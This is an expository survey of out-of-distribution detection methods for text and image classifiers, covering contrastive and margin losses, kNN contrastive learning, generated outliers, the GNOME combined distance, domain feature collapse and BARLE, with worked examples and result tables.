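Contrastive training directly adjusts the distances between texts. In *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021) add a contrastive loss to cross-entropy and treat each known class as if it were unfamiliar text relative to the other classes. They expect features that separate the known classes to separate new ones too.

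The supervised contrastive loss uses embeddings $z$ scaled to length 1. For a batch of $M$ texts,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{scl}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i^{\top}z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i}e^{z_i^{\top}z_a/\tau}},$$

where $P(i)$ contains the other texts with the same label as text $i$. The temperature $\tau$, which Zhou, Liu and Chen set to 0.3, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar texts.

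Four short reviews with invented two-dimensional embeddings show the effect:

| Review | Label | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| "A gripping thriller" | positive | (1, 0) |
| "I loved every scene" | positive | (0, 1) |
| "A dull thriller" | negative | (0.8, 0.6) |
| "I hated every scene" | negative | (−0.6, 0.8) |

Before training, reviews with similar wording lie close together. The gripping thriller has a similarity of 0.8 to the dull thriller, 0 to the loved film (the other positive review) and −0.6 to the hated film. Dividing these similarities by 0.3 and taking exponentials gives about 14.4, 1 and 0.14. The fraction in the formula is therefore 1/15.5 = 0.064, and the loss for the gripping thriller is −log 0.064 = 2.74. The average loss over all four reviews is 2.93.

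Each exponential's share of the total also determines how strong the corresponding pull or push is. Training pulls the gripping thriller towards the loved film with a weight of 1 − 0.064 = 0.94. It pushes the gripping thriller away from the dull thriller with a weight of 0.93 and from the hated film with a weight of only 0.01. Nearly all the push is away from the review with the same wording and the opposite verdict, which is what a developer would want if distances follow style too closely.

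The effect fades quickly. Once the two positive reviews coincide, the two negative ones coincide, and the pairs stand at right angles, the average loss is down to 0.07. Further separation brings little benefit. Zhou, Liu and Chen wanted a wider gap for unfamiliar texts, so they also proposed a margin loss, which uses the unscaled embeddings $h$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{margin}}&=\frac{1}{dM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\lVert h_i-h_p\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{n\in N(i)}\big(\xi-\lVert h_i-h_n\rVert^2\big)_+\Big],\\
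\xi&=\max_i\max_{p\in P(i)}\lVert h_i-h_p\rVert^2.
\end{aligned}
$$

$N(i)$ contains the texts with other labels, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The margin $\xi$ is the largest squared distance between two texts in the batch that share a label.

In the example, both same-label pairs have a squared distance of 2, so the margin $\xi$ is 2. The gripping and dull thrillers are 0.4 apart, which is 1.6 short of the margin, so the loss pushes them apart. The gripping thriller and the hated film are 3.2 apart, which is beyond the margin, so the loss does not push them. Summed over the batch, the pulling terms come to 8 and the pushing terms to 4.4. The loss is therefore 12.4/(2 × 4) = 1.55.

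The margin shrinks as the classes tighten. Once every pair with different labels is farther apart than the widest same-label pair, the pushing terms are zero and the loss only pulls same-label examples together. Later in training, the margin loss therefore does more to tighten each class than to separate the classes. The gap between classes still grows relative to their size, which is how Mahalanobis distance measures it.

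Zhou, Liu and Chen tested both losses with the large version of RoBERTa and four ID datasets, taking the OOD texts from datasets made for other tasks. With Mahalanobis distance, the margin loss lowered the average FPR95 from 7.3% to 1.7%, but the supervised contrastive loss raised it to 10.5%. Classification accuracy hardly changed. In these cross-task pairs, the subject, the style and usually the length change along with the meaning.

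They also held out one class at a time from a single dataset. On 20 Newsgroups, the margin loss improved FPR95 only from 74.1% to 72.7%. On TREC-10, a set of questions classified by answer type, it worsened FPR95 from 56.1% to 61.3%. No combination of training and score reached an AUROC of 0.80 on either dataset. Most of the improvement from the cross-task experiment disappeared when the background was held fixed.

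### Pulling only neighbours together

Both losses pull each class into one compact cluster. Zhou, Liu and Qiu (2022), in *KNN-Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Domain Intent Classification*, argue that this can hide an unseen class that lies within the range of a known one. Suppose a banking assistant has one label for lost and stolen cards. Along some direction, requests about lost cards lie at −3 and −2, requests about stolen cards at 2 and 3, and an unseen request about a damaged card at 0. If training draws all four known requests towards their common centre, they move closer to the unseen request. If it draws each one only towards its nearest neighbour, they settle near −2.5 and 2.5, and the unseen request stays separate from both groups.

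Their loss applies this idea with the $k$ nearest neighbours of each text, written $X_k$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{k\mathrm{NN}}=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{z_j\in X_k}-\log\frac{e^{z_i^{\top}z_j/\tau}}{e^{z_i^{\top}z_j/\tau}+\sum_{z_q\in A}e^{z_i^{\top}z_q/\tau}}.$$

$A$ contains the texts with other labels. Members of the same class that are not among the neighbours appear in neither the numerator nor the denominator, so the loss does not attract or repel them. A class can keep an irregular shape or consist of several groups, as long as other classes are far from it.

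A small batch may not contain a text's real neighbours. Zhou, Liu and Qiu therefore keep a queue of 6,500 to 8,000 recent embeddings, computed with a slowly changing copy of the model so that old and new embeddings stay comparable. For detection they use the local outlier factor, a score that compares how crowded the embeddings are around a text and around its neighbours. It does not assume that the classes are Gaussian. They found that only 57% of CLINC150 classes passed a test for a Gaussian distribution when embedded with an earlier contrastive method.

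They held out classes from two datasets: BANKING, which has 77 types of customer request, and StackOverflow, which has 20 classes. The table gives their F1 scores for the unfamiliar texts, in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are unfamiliar) and recall (the share of unfamiliar texts that are flagged).

| Dataset, share of classes known | Whole-class contrastive loss | Neighbours only | Best other method |
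|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING, 25% | 89.0 | 90.2 | 84.6 |
| BANKING, 50% | 80.4 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| StackOverflow, 25% | 84.5 | 92.7 | 90.9 |
| StackOverflow, 50% | 85.0 | 88.4 | 87.3 |

The first two columns of results use the local outlier factor, and the last column excludes contrastive methods. The neighbour loss did best in all four settings. Because the familiar and unfamiliar texts come from the same dataset, these results are better evidence about new meaning than a cross-task comparison.

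However, the F1 figures need a baseline. With a quarter of the classes known and the test texts spread evenly across classes, about three quarters of the texts are OOD, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 86%. The whole-class loss scores slightly below that on StackOverflow, and the best BANKING result is only about four points above it. Zhou, Liu and Qiu also suggest that part of their improvement on CLINC150 comes from the queue, which supplies more texts to push away from. Choosing only neighbours may therefore help less than it appears to in the table.

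### Training on generated outliers

All the methods so far rely on a gap that forms as a side effect of separating known classes. Outlier training instead shows the model examples of unfamiliar text. A classifier with $K$ known labels gets an extra label, $K+1$, for OOD text. Training groups the outliers under that label and separates them from the known classes. To be detected, a new class must then resemble the outliers more than it resembles any known class, but it no longer has to fall in the gap between known classes.

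Suitable outliers are hard to collect, so Abbas, Azmat and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, a 2024 language model, write them (*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, 2025). For unfamiliar text from the same domain, they put in-distribution (ID) examples in the prompt and asked for texts of a different class. For text from another domain, the model first wrote a few examples, then used them as patterns for the rest. After removing repetitive and low-quality texts, the researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to recognise two known classes and the outliers.

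Their hardest test used BeaverTails, a collection of prompts with harmful and harmless responses. The familiar data concerned non-violent unethical behaviour, and the unfamiliar data came from other categories of harm in the same collection. The table gives FPR95. The four other scores, including MSP, are confidence-type scores from a classifier trained without outliers.

| Unfamiliar categories | Four other scores | Generated outliers | Real outliers |
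|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content; drugs and weapons | 90–98% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Discrimination; hate speech | 92–95% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

Generated outliers helped substantially, but the detector still missed more than half of the unfamiliar texts. In the row for sexual content, drugs and weapons, the generated outliers also lowered accuracy on the familiar task from 83.5% to 68.9%. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the close similarity between the two groups of text. They did not test Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance, so we cannot tell from the table whether generated outliers improve on those scores.

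Results were much better when the background changed too. With online comments as the familiar data, FPR95 was 0% for mathematics problems and 10.2% for film reviews from SST-2. A smaller generator with eight billion parameters was nearly as useful, giving an FPR95 of 13.6% on the film reviews.

The main difficulty is deciding what the outliers should be about. Zhou, Liu and Qiu object that hand-made outliers reflect their makers' assumptions and cannot cover every class that might appear, and the same objection applies to generated outliers. Abbas and colleagues trained a separate model for each pair of datasets, using outliers that imitated the unfamiliar dataset in that pair. In practice, a developer would have to predict what kind of unfamiliar text will arrive.

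One of their experiments suggests that the outliers used in training need not exactly match those to be detected. A model trained on generated counterparts of hateful statements and mathematics problems, but no programming problems, detected every Python programming problem at the usual threshold. But programming problems differ from online comments in form as well as meaning, so the result shows transfer between kinds of background more clearly than transfer to an unforeseen meaning.

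### Whether contrastive losses improve the detection of new meaning

Chen and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with the two losses of Zhou, Liu and Chen, using the base version of RoBERTa and Mahalanobis distance throughout. Four of their eight tests are background shifts between datasets with the same labels, and the rest are semantic shifts, where the unfamiliar classes or requests come from the same dataset as the familiar ones. The table gives FPR95, averaged over five training runs.

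| ID data | Shift | Ordinary fine-tuning | With contrastive loss | With margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | background | 91.3% | 88.1% | 32.6% |
| IMDB | background | 47.8% | 63.1% | 4.7% |
| Twitter | background | 88.5% | 84.5% | 72.5% |
| Jigsaw (Wikipedia comments) | background | 96.3% | 94.6% | 96.9% |
| **Average** | **background** | **81.0%** | **82.6%** | **51.7%** |
| NewsCategory (HuffPost) | semantic | 58.2% | 67.0% | 59.3% |
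| AGNews | semantic | 64.1% | 69.3% | 67.5% |
| ROSTD | semantic | 1.1% | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| CLINC150 | semantic | 12.3% | 12.9% | 12.4% |
| **Average** | **semantic** | **33.9%** | **38.2%** | **37.6%** |

Ordinary fine-tuning detected all four semantic shifts better than fine-tuning with the margin loss or the contrastive loss. The averages exaggerate the harm from the margin loss, since ROSTD alone accounts for about two thirds of the increase and the difference on CLINC150 is negligible. Most of the harm from the contrastive loss was on the two news datasets.

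The margin loss had a large effect on the detection of background shift, mostly in the two film-review tests, probably because it makes the known classes very compact. A review from another source may give a clear verdict but still fall outside the small region that the familiar reviews occupy. The detector would then be more sensitive to any departure from the familiar texts, including changes in length and style.

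The results of Zhou, Liu and Chen agree with this better than their main improvement, from 7.3% to 1.7%, suggests. They measured that improvement on cross-task pairs, where sensitivity to background helps. On similar pairs, Chen and colleagues found that the margin loss reduced FPR95 from 48.8% to 29.4% with SST-2 as the ID data but raised it from 15.8% to 18.5% with 20 Newsgroups. When Zhou, Liu and Chen held out classes from a single dataset, their own loss made little difference.

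The experiments of Zhou, Liu and Qiu suggest the opposite. On BANKING with a quarter of the classes known, they list an F1 of 62.5% for cross-entropy training and 89.0% for the whole-class contrastive loss. But they took many of the baseline figures from earlier papers, and F1 depends on the threshold. Flagging every text would give an F1 of 86%, far above the cross-entropy figure, so that detector's threshold must have let through many unfamiliar requests that a stricter one might have caught. The comparison by Chen and colleagues is stronger evidence on this point because it uses FPR95 and AUROC, which do not depend on each paper's choice of threshold.

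## The view that each kind of shift needs its own representation

Chen and colleagues concluded from their eight tests that fine-tuning on labels makes new meaning easier to detect and a new background harder to detect, so a detector that relies on one embedding will detect one of these shifts poorly. Because developers rarely know which kind of unfamiliar text will arrive, Chen and colleagues propose keeping both the pretrained and the fine-tuned embedding and measuring a distance in each.

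### The trade-off in eight tests

They compared twelve detectors. Four use a classifier's confidence (MSP and three variants), and one uses the perplexity of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the in-distribution texts. The other seven measure the distances between RoBERTa embeddings or their density.

Two background tests use film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB, and each dataset serves once as the ID data. Two more tests pair Twitter posts with Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments in the same way, with each text labelled toxic or harmless. The table gives FPR95, and its last column is for GNOME, a combined score explained below.

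| ID → OOD | Perplexity | MSP | Mahalanobis, pretrained | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | GNOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDB | 64.7% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 7.3% | 79.2% | 1.5% | 47.8% | 8.2% |
| Twitter → Jigsaw | 94.5% | 89.8% | 44.4% | 88.5% | 53.4% |
| Jigsaw → Twitter | 96.8% | 96.3% | 73.7% | 96.3% | 85.9% |
| **Background average** | **65.8%** | **88.9%** | **29.9%** | **81.0%** | **36.9%** |
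| NewsCategory, new categories | 93.5% | 72.2% | 90.1% | 58.2% | 64.8% |
| AGNews, new categories | 95.8% | 85.1% | 87.6% | 64.1% | 63.3% |
| ROSTD, new requests | 87.0% | 51.2% | 31.3% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| CLINC150, new requests | 97.4% | 19.1% | 73.3% | 12.3% | 14.9% |
| **Semantic average** | **93.4%** | **56.9%** | **70.7%** | **33.9%** | **36.1%** |

With Mahalanobis distance, the pretrained model did better in all four background tests, and the fine-tuned model did better in all four semantic tests. Nearest-neighbour distance gave almost the same averages, where lower is better. Fine-tuning raised the average from 28.7% to 81.0% for background shift and lowered it from 63.9% to 32.8% for semantic shift. The trade-off also appeared with BERT and RoBERTa-large.

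Performance varied widely between the tests behind these averages. The pretrained model detected nearly every unfamiliar film review, but the two review datasets also differ greatly in length. On the toxicity data, it missed 44% of the Wikipedia comments and 74% of the tweets. Perplexity did even worse there. With tweets as the ID data, it ranked most Wikipedia comments as more familiar than the tweets (AUROC 0.346), probably because their wording is easier to predict.

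ROSTD is unusually easy for a semantic test. The pretrained model already detected 69% of the new requests in ROSTD, perhaps because their background differs too. Without ROSTD, the semantic averages would be 84% for the pretrained model and 45% for the fine-tuned one. Excluding it preserves the trade-off but makes the fine-tuned detector look much less reliable.

The size of the trade-off also depends on how the embedding is computed. The main tests use RoBERTa's vector for the marker at the start of each text. When Chen and colleagues instead averaged the token vectors of the first and last layers, the pretrained model's FPR95 fell from 70.7% to 47.5% on the semantic tests and rose from 29.9% to 36.0% on the background tests. Part of the pretrained model's weakness on semantic shift therefore came from the choice of vector.

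### What fine-tuning removes

Chen and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning destroys general information about language that isn't needed to predict the labels. They checked this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict one property from a model's embeddings. One probe predicted sentence length, and the other, called bigram shift, predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Each was trained on 100,000 sentences and tested on 10,000.

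They applied both probes to versions of RoBERTa saved at successive points during fine-tuning on SST-2. As the model got better at classifying reviews, both probes and the detection of IMDB reviews became less accurate. This fits the explanation, but many things change during fine-tuning, and the three measures could decline together without one causing another.

A second experiment changed the training to protect pretrained features, which should reduce the problem if the loss of those features causes it. The table gives average FPR95 with Mahalanobis distance.

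| Training | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| RecAdam, an optimiser that discourages large departures from the pretrained weights | 78.4% | 33.1% |
| Learning rate ten times higher for the classification layer | 76.2% | 31.6% |
| Classification layer trained first, then the whole model | 60.3% | 41.6% |

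All three methods helped with background shift, as expected from the explanation, but none came close to the model without fine-tuning. The first two also helped slightly with semantic shift, so improving detection of one kind of shift does not always worsen detection of the other. The third helped by far the most with background shift but made semantic detection about eight points worse.

Other results suggest that fine-tuning can harm detection much less. In *BARLE*, Duan, Yang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-2 with the ordinary classification loss. With Mahalanobis distance, this model missed only 1.8% of IMDB reviews, compared with 91.3% for Chen and colleagues' smaller model. Model size alone probably does not explain the difference, because Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa-large still missed 83.3% on average across the background tests.

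Duan and colleagues also trained on about ten times as many examples as Chen and colleagues, with a learning rate at most one twentieth as high. The lower learning rate may have preserved more of the pretrained features by making updates smaller. Duan and colleagues' classifier was 96% accurate, against 94% for Chen and colleagues' model, so it did not keep the background information at the expense of accuracy.

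### Combining the two distances

GNOME, the score that Chen and colleagues propose, averages the Mahalanobis distances from the pretrained and the fine-tuned model. The two distances can have very different scales, so each is first standardised:

$$S_{\mathrm{GNOME}}(x)=-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{D_{\mathrm{pre}}(x)-\mu_{\mathrm{pre}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}}+\frac{D_{\mathrm{ft}}(x)-\mu_{\mathrm{ft}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{ft}}}\right].$$

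$D_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $D_{\mathrm{ft}}$ are the two distances, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each distance's mean and standard deviation on ID validation texts. The two parts have equal weight because a developer without OOD examples has no basis for choosing other weights.

Suppose that the pretrained distance has a mean of 800 and a standard deviation of 100 on film reviews, and that the fine-tuned distance has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 250. Four texts might then score as follows:

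| Text | Pretrained distance | Standardised | Fine-tuned distance | Standardised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review | 750 | −0.5 | 625 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Book review | 1,200 | 4 | 500 | 0 | 2 |
| Refund request | 800 | 0 | 1,500 | 4 | 2 |
| Recipe | 1,200 | 4 | 1,500 | 4 | 4 |

The GNOME score is the last column with its sign reversed. Without standardisation, the fine-tuned distance would dominate the average in this example because it varies more. Something similar may have happened when Chen and colleagues averaged the raw distances in their experiments. FPR95 improved from 36.1% to 33.3% on semantic shift but worsened from 36.9% to 44.0% on background shift.

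Averaging can also weaken detection, because it adds the random variation of a distance that may contain no useful evidence. If the two standardised distances are independent on familiar texts, their average has a standard deviation of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The book review's average of 2 is then 2/0.71 = 2.8 standard deviations from normal, instead of 4.

Suppose also that the scores of book reviews follow a normal curve with the same spread. At the usual threshold, the pretrained distance alone would miss about 1% of book reviews, the fine-tuned distance alone 95%, and the average of the two about 12%. For recipes, the two distances reinforce each other, and the average would miss almost none.

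GNOME's FPR95 was 7.0 points worse than the pretrained distance's on background shift and 2.2 points worse than the fine-tuned distance's on semantic shift. Averaged over all eight tests, its FPR95 was 36.5%, better than the 44.6% of the best single detector, which used the margin loss. When Chen and colleagues used SST-2 as the ID data and texts from other tasks as the OOD data, GNOME had an FPR95 of 26.0%, compared with 35.8% for the pretrained distance and 48.8% for the fine-tuned one.

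Using two models does not by itself explain GNOME's improvement. Combining the Mahalanobis scores of two separately fine-tuned models gave an average FPR95 of 56.1%, and combining five gave 55.4%. But GNOME's advantage shrinks with a better pretrained embedding. When the embedding averaged the token vectors of the first and last layers, the pretrained distance alone gave 41.8% and GNOME gave 35.9%.

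### Domain feature collapse

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical reason for the loss of background information. It proves that training with labels can discard the features of the domain. The proof uses the same method of counting bits as the label-blindness theorem, which three of the same researchers had proved earlier that year. That theorem shows that training without labels can discard the features that determine a label.

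The theorem divides an input into domain features $x_d$ and class features $x_y$ and assumes the two are independent. Every training example comes from the same domain, and the class features alone determine the label. If training compresses the representation $z$ as the earlier theorem assumes, then $I(x_d;z)=0$, so the representation contains no information about the domain features. For example, if reviewers choose between "film" and "movie" regardless of their verdict, a sentiment classifier would discard information about which word they chose.

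However, the theorem measures information only over the training data, where every text is a film review, so it does not prove that the detector must fail on a new domain. A network could ignore the difference between "film" and "movie" and still respond strongly to "chapter", because the training data do not determine its response to words it was not trained on. As in the earlier theorem, full compression is an idealisation.

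Their experiments use images from eleven single-domain collections, such as satellite photographs, butterflies and slides of colon tissue. They held out a third of the classes in each collection as in-domain OOD data and used images of other kinds, including handwritten digits and chest X-rays, as out-of-domain data. The table gives average FPR95 for ten collections, with the image model DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning.

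| Detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, pretrained | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 62.5% | 18.5% |
| MSP, fine-tuned | 65.4% | 43.0% |
| Domain filter, then nearest neighbour | 65.2% | 3.2% |
| Domain filter, then Mahalanobis | 62.1% | 2.9% |

Fine-tuning again improved detection of new classes and worsened detection of new domains. But it removed only some of the domain information, since every fine-tuned detector was still better at detecting other domains than new classes in the same domain. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that poor detection does not prove the information is gone, because the representation may contain information that the score doesn't use.

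The domain filter in the last two rows keeps the two representations separate. It first measures the distance from an input to its 50th-nearest training example in the pretrained embedding. If the distance exceeds the 99th percentile for training examples, the system rejects the input as out of domain. Otherwise, a second detector uses the fine-tuned embedding to check whether the input belongs to a new class. In the film-review example, the first stage should reject the book review and the second should reject the refund request.

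Yang and colleagues prefer this to averaging because the weaker score cannot lower the stronger one. The filter greatly improved the detection of other domains but changed the detection of new classes by only a few points at most, and more than 60% of the new classes still went undetected.

The filter rejects about 1% of familiar inputs before they reach the second stage, and its threshold is sensitive to outliers. The eleventh collection, which Yang and colleagues left out of the averages, contains pictures of rocks, including one of a marble countertop. Such outliers raised the threshold so far that the filter with nearest-neighbour distance missed 52.5% of out-of-domain images when the second model was a fine-tuned ResNet, another image network. Moving the cutoff to the 98th percentile reduced this to 27.9% but caused the filter to reject more familiar images.

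Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) describe a related conflict in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. The more tightly a network layer clusters each class, the better it detects OOD data and the worse it generalises. Like Chen and colleagues, they conclude that one feature space cannot serve both purposes, but their trade-off is between detection and generalisation rather than between two kinds of detection.

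### Training background back into one embedding

The case for two representations would be weaker if training could preserve background information in a single model. Duan and colleagues try to do this by showing a classifier altered copies of its training texts. A masked language model replaces one randomly chosen word at a time, choosing each substitute from its 100 most probable candidates, until it has replaced a set share of the words. It leaves common function words unchanged. "A sane and breathtakingly creative film" becomes "a massive and perfectly executed painting", which is still praise but no longer about a film.

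The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{semantic}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{background}}.$$

The first part is the usual cross-entropy loss. The other two are contrastive losses with a margin. Duan and colleagues set α to 1.5 and β to 2. The semantic loss groups the original texts by label. The background loss draws the original texts together and pushes them away from the altered copies. The model must therefore learn to distinguish "film" from "painting", even though this does not help it recognise praise.

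The table gives FPR95 for RoBERTa-large with Mahalanobis distance. The model in the middle column used English sentences from a translation dataset instead of the altered copies.

| ID → OOD | Ordinary fine-tuning | Outside text | BARLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo questions → AGNews | 43.6% | 28.8% | 21.8% |
| SST-2 → Amazon | 4.3% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Amazon → SST-2 | 41.1% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| Amazon → IMDB | 96.4% | 90.4% | 65.0% |
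| Amazon books → DVDs | 96.1% | 94.0% | 85.7% |
| Amazon books → electronics | 84.0% | 92.3% | 86.6% |
| Amazon books → kitchen appliances | 88.9% | 92.8% | 89.8% |

BARLE worked best when the source of the text changed. When only the type of Amazon product changed, it missed more than 85% of the unfamiliar reviews, and in two of the three cases it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

The altered copies are also less pure examples of background shift than intended. Duan and colleagues found that the copies and the originals had similar overall distributions of positive and negative sentiment, but an individual copy could still differ in sentiment from its original because the procedure can replace the words that express it. In one of their examples, a complaint that a film runs too long becomes a sentence about a stalled lawsuit. The model may therefore learn some changes of meaning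 along with changes of background.

Duan and colleagues did not test BARLE on semantic shift, so their results do not show that one embedding can detect both kinds of shift. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) pursue the same goal for images. They train a classifier to reproduce the part of a frozen general-purpose model's information that training on class labels would suppress.

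A single model also produces several embeddings, one per layer. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) reports that the last layer is rarely the best one for detection. Its method combines the scores from all layers and performs about as well as the best single layer, without needing to know which one that is. If different layers suit different shifts, a system could get some of the benefit of two representations without running a second model.

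Larger pretrained models may also narrow the trade-off. Barkley and colleagues used Qwen3-4B embeddings to detect new CLINC150 requests, and the same embeddings gave an AUROC of 0.951 with SST film reviews as the ID data and other datasets as the OOD data. One pretrained embedding did fairly well on both tests. However, the film-review test mixes changes of meaning and background, and smaller models fine-tuned on labels still do better on CLINC150.

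### Telling the two shifts apart

In the worked example, the book review and the refund request have the same GNOME score, so we can't tell from the score whether the classifier's label might still be right. Jaziri and colleagues point out that different shifts carry different risks and need different responses, and Li and colleagues argue that researchers must distinguish detecting semantic shift from detecting covariate shift.

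One reply is to report a separate score for each kind of shift instead of averaging the two. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift in images as separate, each with its own detector. The semantic detector would flag a bicycle if the system had never learned that category, while the covariate detector would flag night-time pictures of familiar objects, on which accuracy may fall.

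*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* divides the features of each image into a semantic part and a covariate part and measures the distance to the nearest ID image in each:

$$D_{\mathrm{sem}}(x)=\min_{x'\in\mathrm{ID}}\operatorname{dist}(x_{\mathrm{sem}},x'_{\mathrm{sem}}),\qquad D_{\mathrm{cov}}(x)=\min_{x'\in\mathrm{ID}}\operatorname{dist}(x_{\mathrm{cov}},x'_{\mathrm{cov}}).$$

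Another approach, from *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021), derives two scores from one classifier. It factors the gap between the highest label score and the average label score into the length of the embedding and a term that depends on the labels' weight vectors and their angles to the embedding. The length is the score for covariate shift, and the other term is the score for a change of class.

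Suppose a classifier has two labels whose weight vectors have length 1 and point in opposite directions. An embedding of length 5 whose angle to the first vector has a cosine of 0.8 gives label scores of 4 and −4, so the gap between the highest score and the average is 4. Halving either the length or the cosine reduces the gap to 2. A detector can distinguish these two changes by measuring the length and cosine separately, but not from the gap alone.

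In practice, the two factors often change together. Adding noise to a picture is a covariate shift, but it can also change the second factor by making the class harder to recognise. The paper therefore presents the division mainly as a clean way to think about the problem and predicts that better scores will separate the shifts more fully.

For text, a system could report the two distances that GNOME computes. In the worked example, they would be 4 and 0 for the book review, 0 and 4 for the refund request, and 4 and 4 for the recipe. The two-stage filter gives less information about the recipe because it rejects the text for its background without checking its meaning. Using two thresholds can also reject more familiar texts. If each threshold accepts 95% of them, the two together reject between 5% and 10%.

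Chen and colleagues did not test whether the two distances can identify the kind of shift, but their error rates suggest that an operator who used them this way would often be misled. The pretrained distance flagged about 69% of the new ROSTD requests, which would make a semantic shift look like a background shift as well. With IMDB as the ID data, the fine-tuned distance flagged 52% of the SST-2 reviews, which would suggest a new meaning, although these were also positive and negative film reviews.

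## The view that detectors trained only on familiar data answer the wrong question

Keeping two embeddings gives a detector more information about each text, but both distances still come from familiar data alone, which Li and colleagues regard as the basic problem. A distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a confidence score measures whether the model's prediction among the known labels is uncertain. Neither measures what an operator wants to know, which is whether the input came from a different distribution. Li and colleagues conclude that new scores and cleaner benchmarks cannot fix a detector built from a classifier that has seen only familiar data.

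Bayes' rule shows what such a detector lacks. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is OOD, then

$$\frac{p(\mathrm{OOD}\mid x)}{p(\mathrm{ID}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid\mathrm{OOD})}{p(x\mid\mathrm{ID})}.$$

Familiar data provide information about $p(x\mid\mathrm{ID})$ but none about $p(x\mid\mathrm{OOD})$, which depends on what kind of unfamiliar text will arrive. The best ranking of texts differs between two systems trained on the same film reviews if one will receive book reviews and the other refund requests.

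### Two ways for a distance to fail

Almost all the experiments behind this argument use images. Li and colleagues took features from four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled ID and OOD features and tested it on held-out examples. A real detector has no such labels, so they treat the oracle's AUROC, $A_{\mathrm{oracle}}$, as the upper limit for any score computed from the same features.

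They also gave the Mahalanobis score some help. They pooled the ID and OOD features, found the directions of greatest variation, and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number gave the best AUROC, $A_{\mathrm{sel}}$. The error of the ordinary score then splits into three parts:

$$1-A_{\mathrm{Maha}}=\underbrace{(1-A_{\mathrm{oracle}})}_{\text{features do not separate}}+\underbrace{(A_{\mathrm{sel}}-A_{\mathrm{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant directions}}+\underbrace{(A_{\mathrm{oracle}}-A_{\mathrm{sel}})}_{\text{other}}.$$

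For example, if the ordinary score reached 0.70, the selected directions 0.82 and the oracle 0.90, the total error of 0.30 would consist of 0.10 that remains even with the oracle, 0.12 that the selected directions remove and 0.08 that only the oracle removes.

Detectors fail partly because the features they use do not separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish cats, trucks and airplanes, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The task did not require the network to learn how dogs differ from cats, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. The larger ImageNet classifiers had the same problem to a lesser degree, since even the oracle could not clearly separate the most difficult OOD images from the familiar ones.

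The oracle is only an approximate limit, however, because it is linear. A distance score could detect unfamiliar inputs that lay on both sides of the familiar ones along some direction, but a linear classifier could not.

Irrelevant directions caused much of the remaining error. Keeping only the selected directions produced the average gain of more than ten points mentioned earlier, and it nearly closed the gap to the oracle for the two vision transformers. But with one of the transformers, keeping 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of new classes, improved detection of those photographs and worsened detection of textures and wildlife photographs.

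Balachandran (2026) proves a related result in *Decodable but Not Detectable*. When the familiar and unfamiliar groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score depends on how many standard deviations the unfamiliar group has shifted, but not on the direction of the shift. A detector fitted only to familiar data therefore cannot give the useful direction more weight.

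### Doubt about the label

Confidence scores fail when a familiar input is ambiguous or an unfamiliar one is unambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier often splits its confidence among labels. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, confidence-type scores had AUROCs of only about 0.6. Classifiers also gave pictures of striped textures as much confidence as familiar photographs, and detection was close to guessing. Across 14 models and three OOD datasets, maximum softmax probability (MSP) missed 66.5% of unfamiliar images at the usual threshold.

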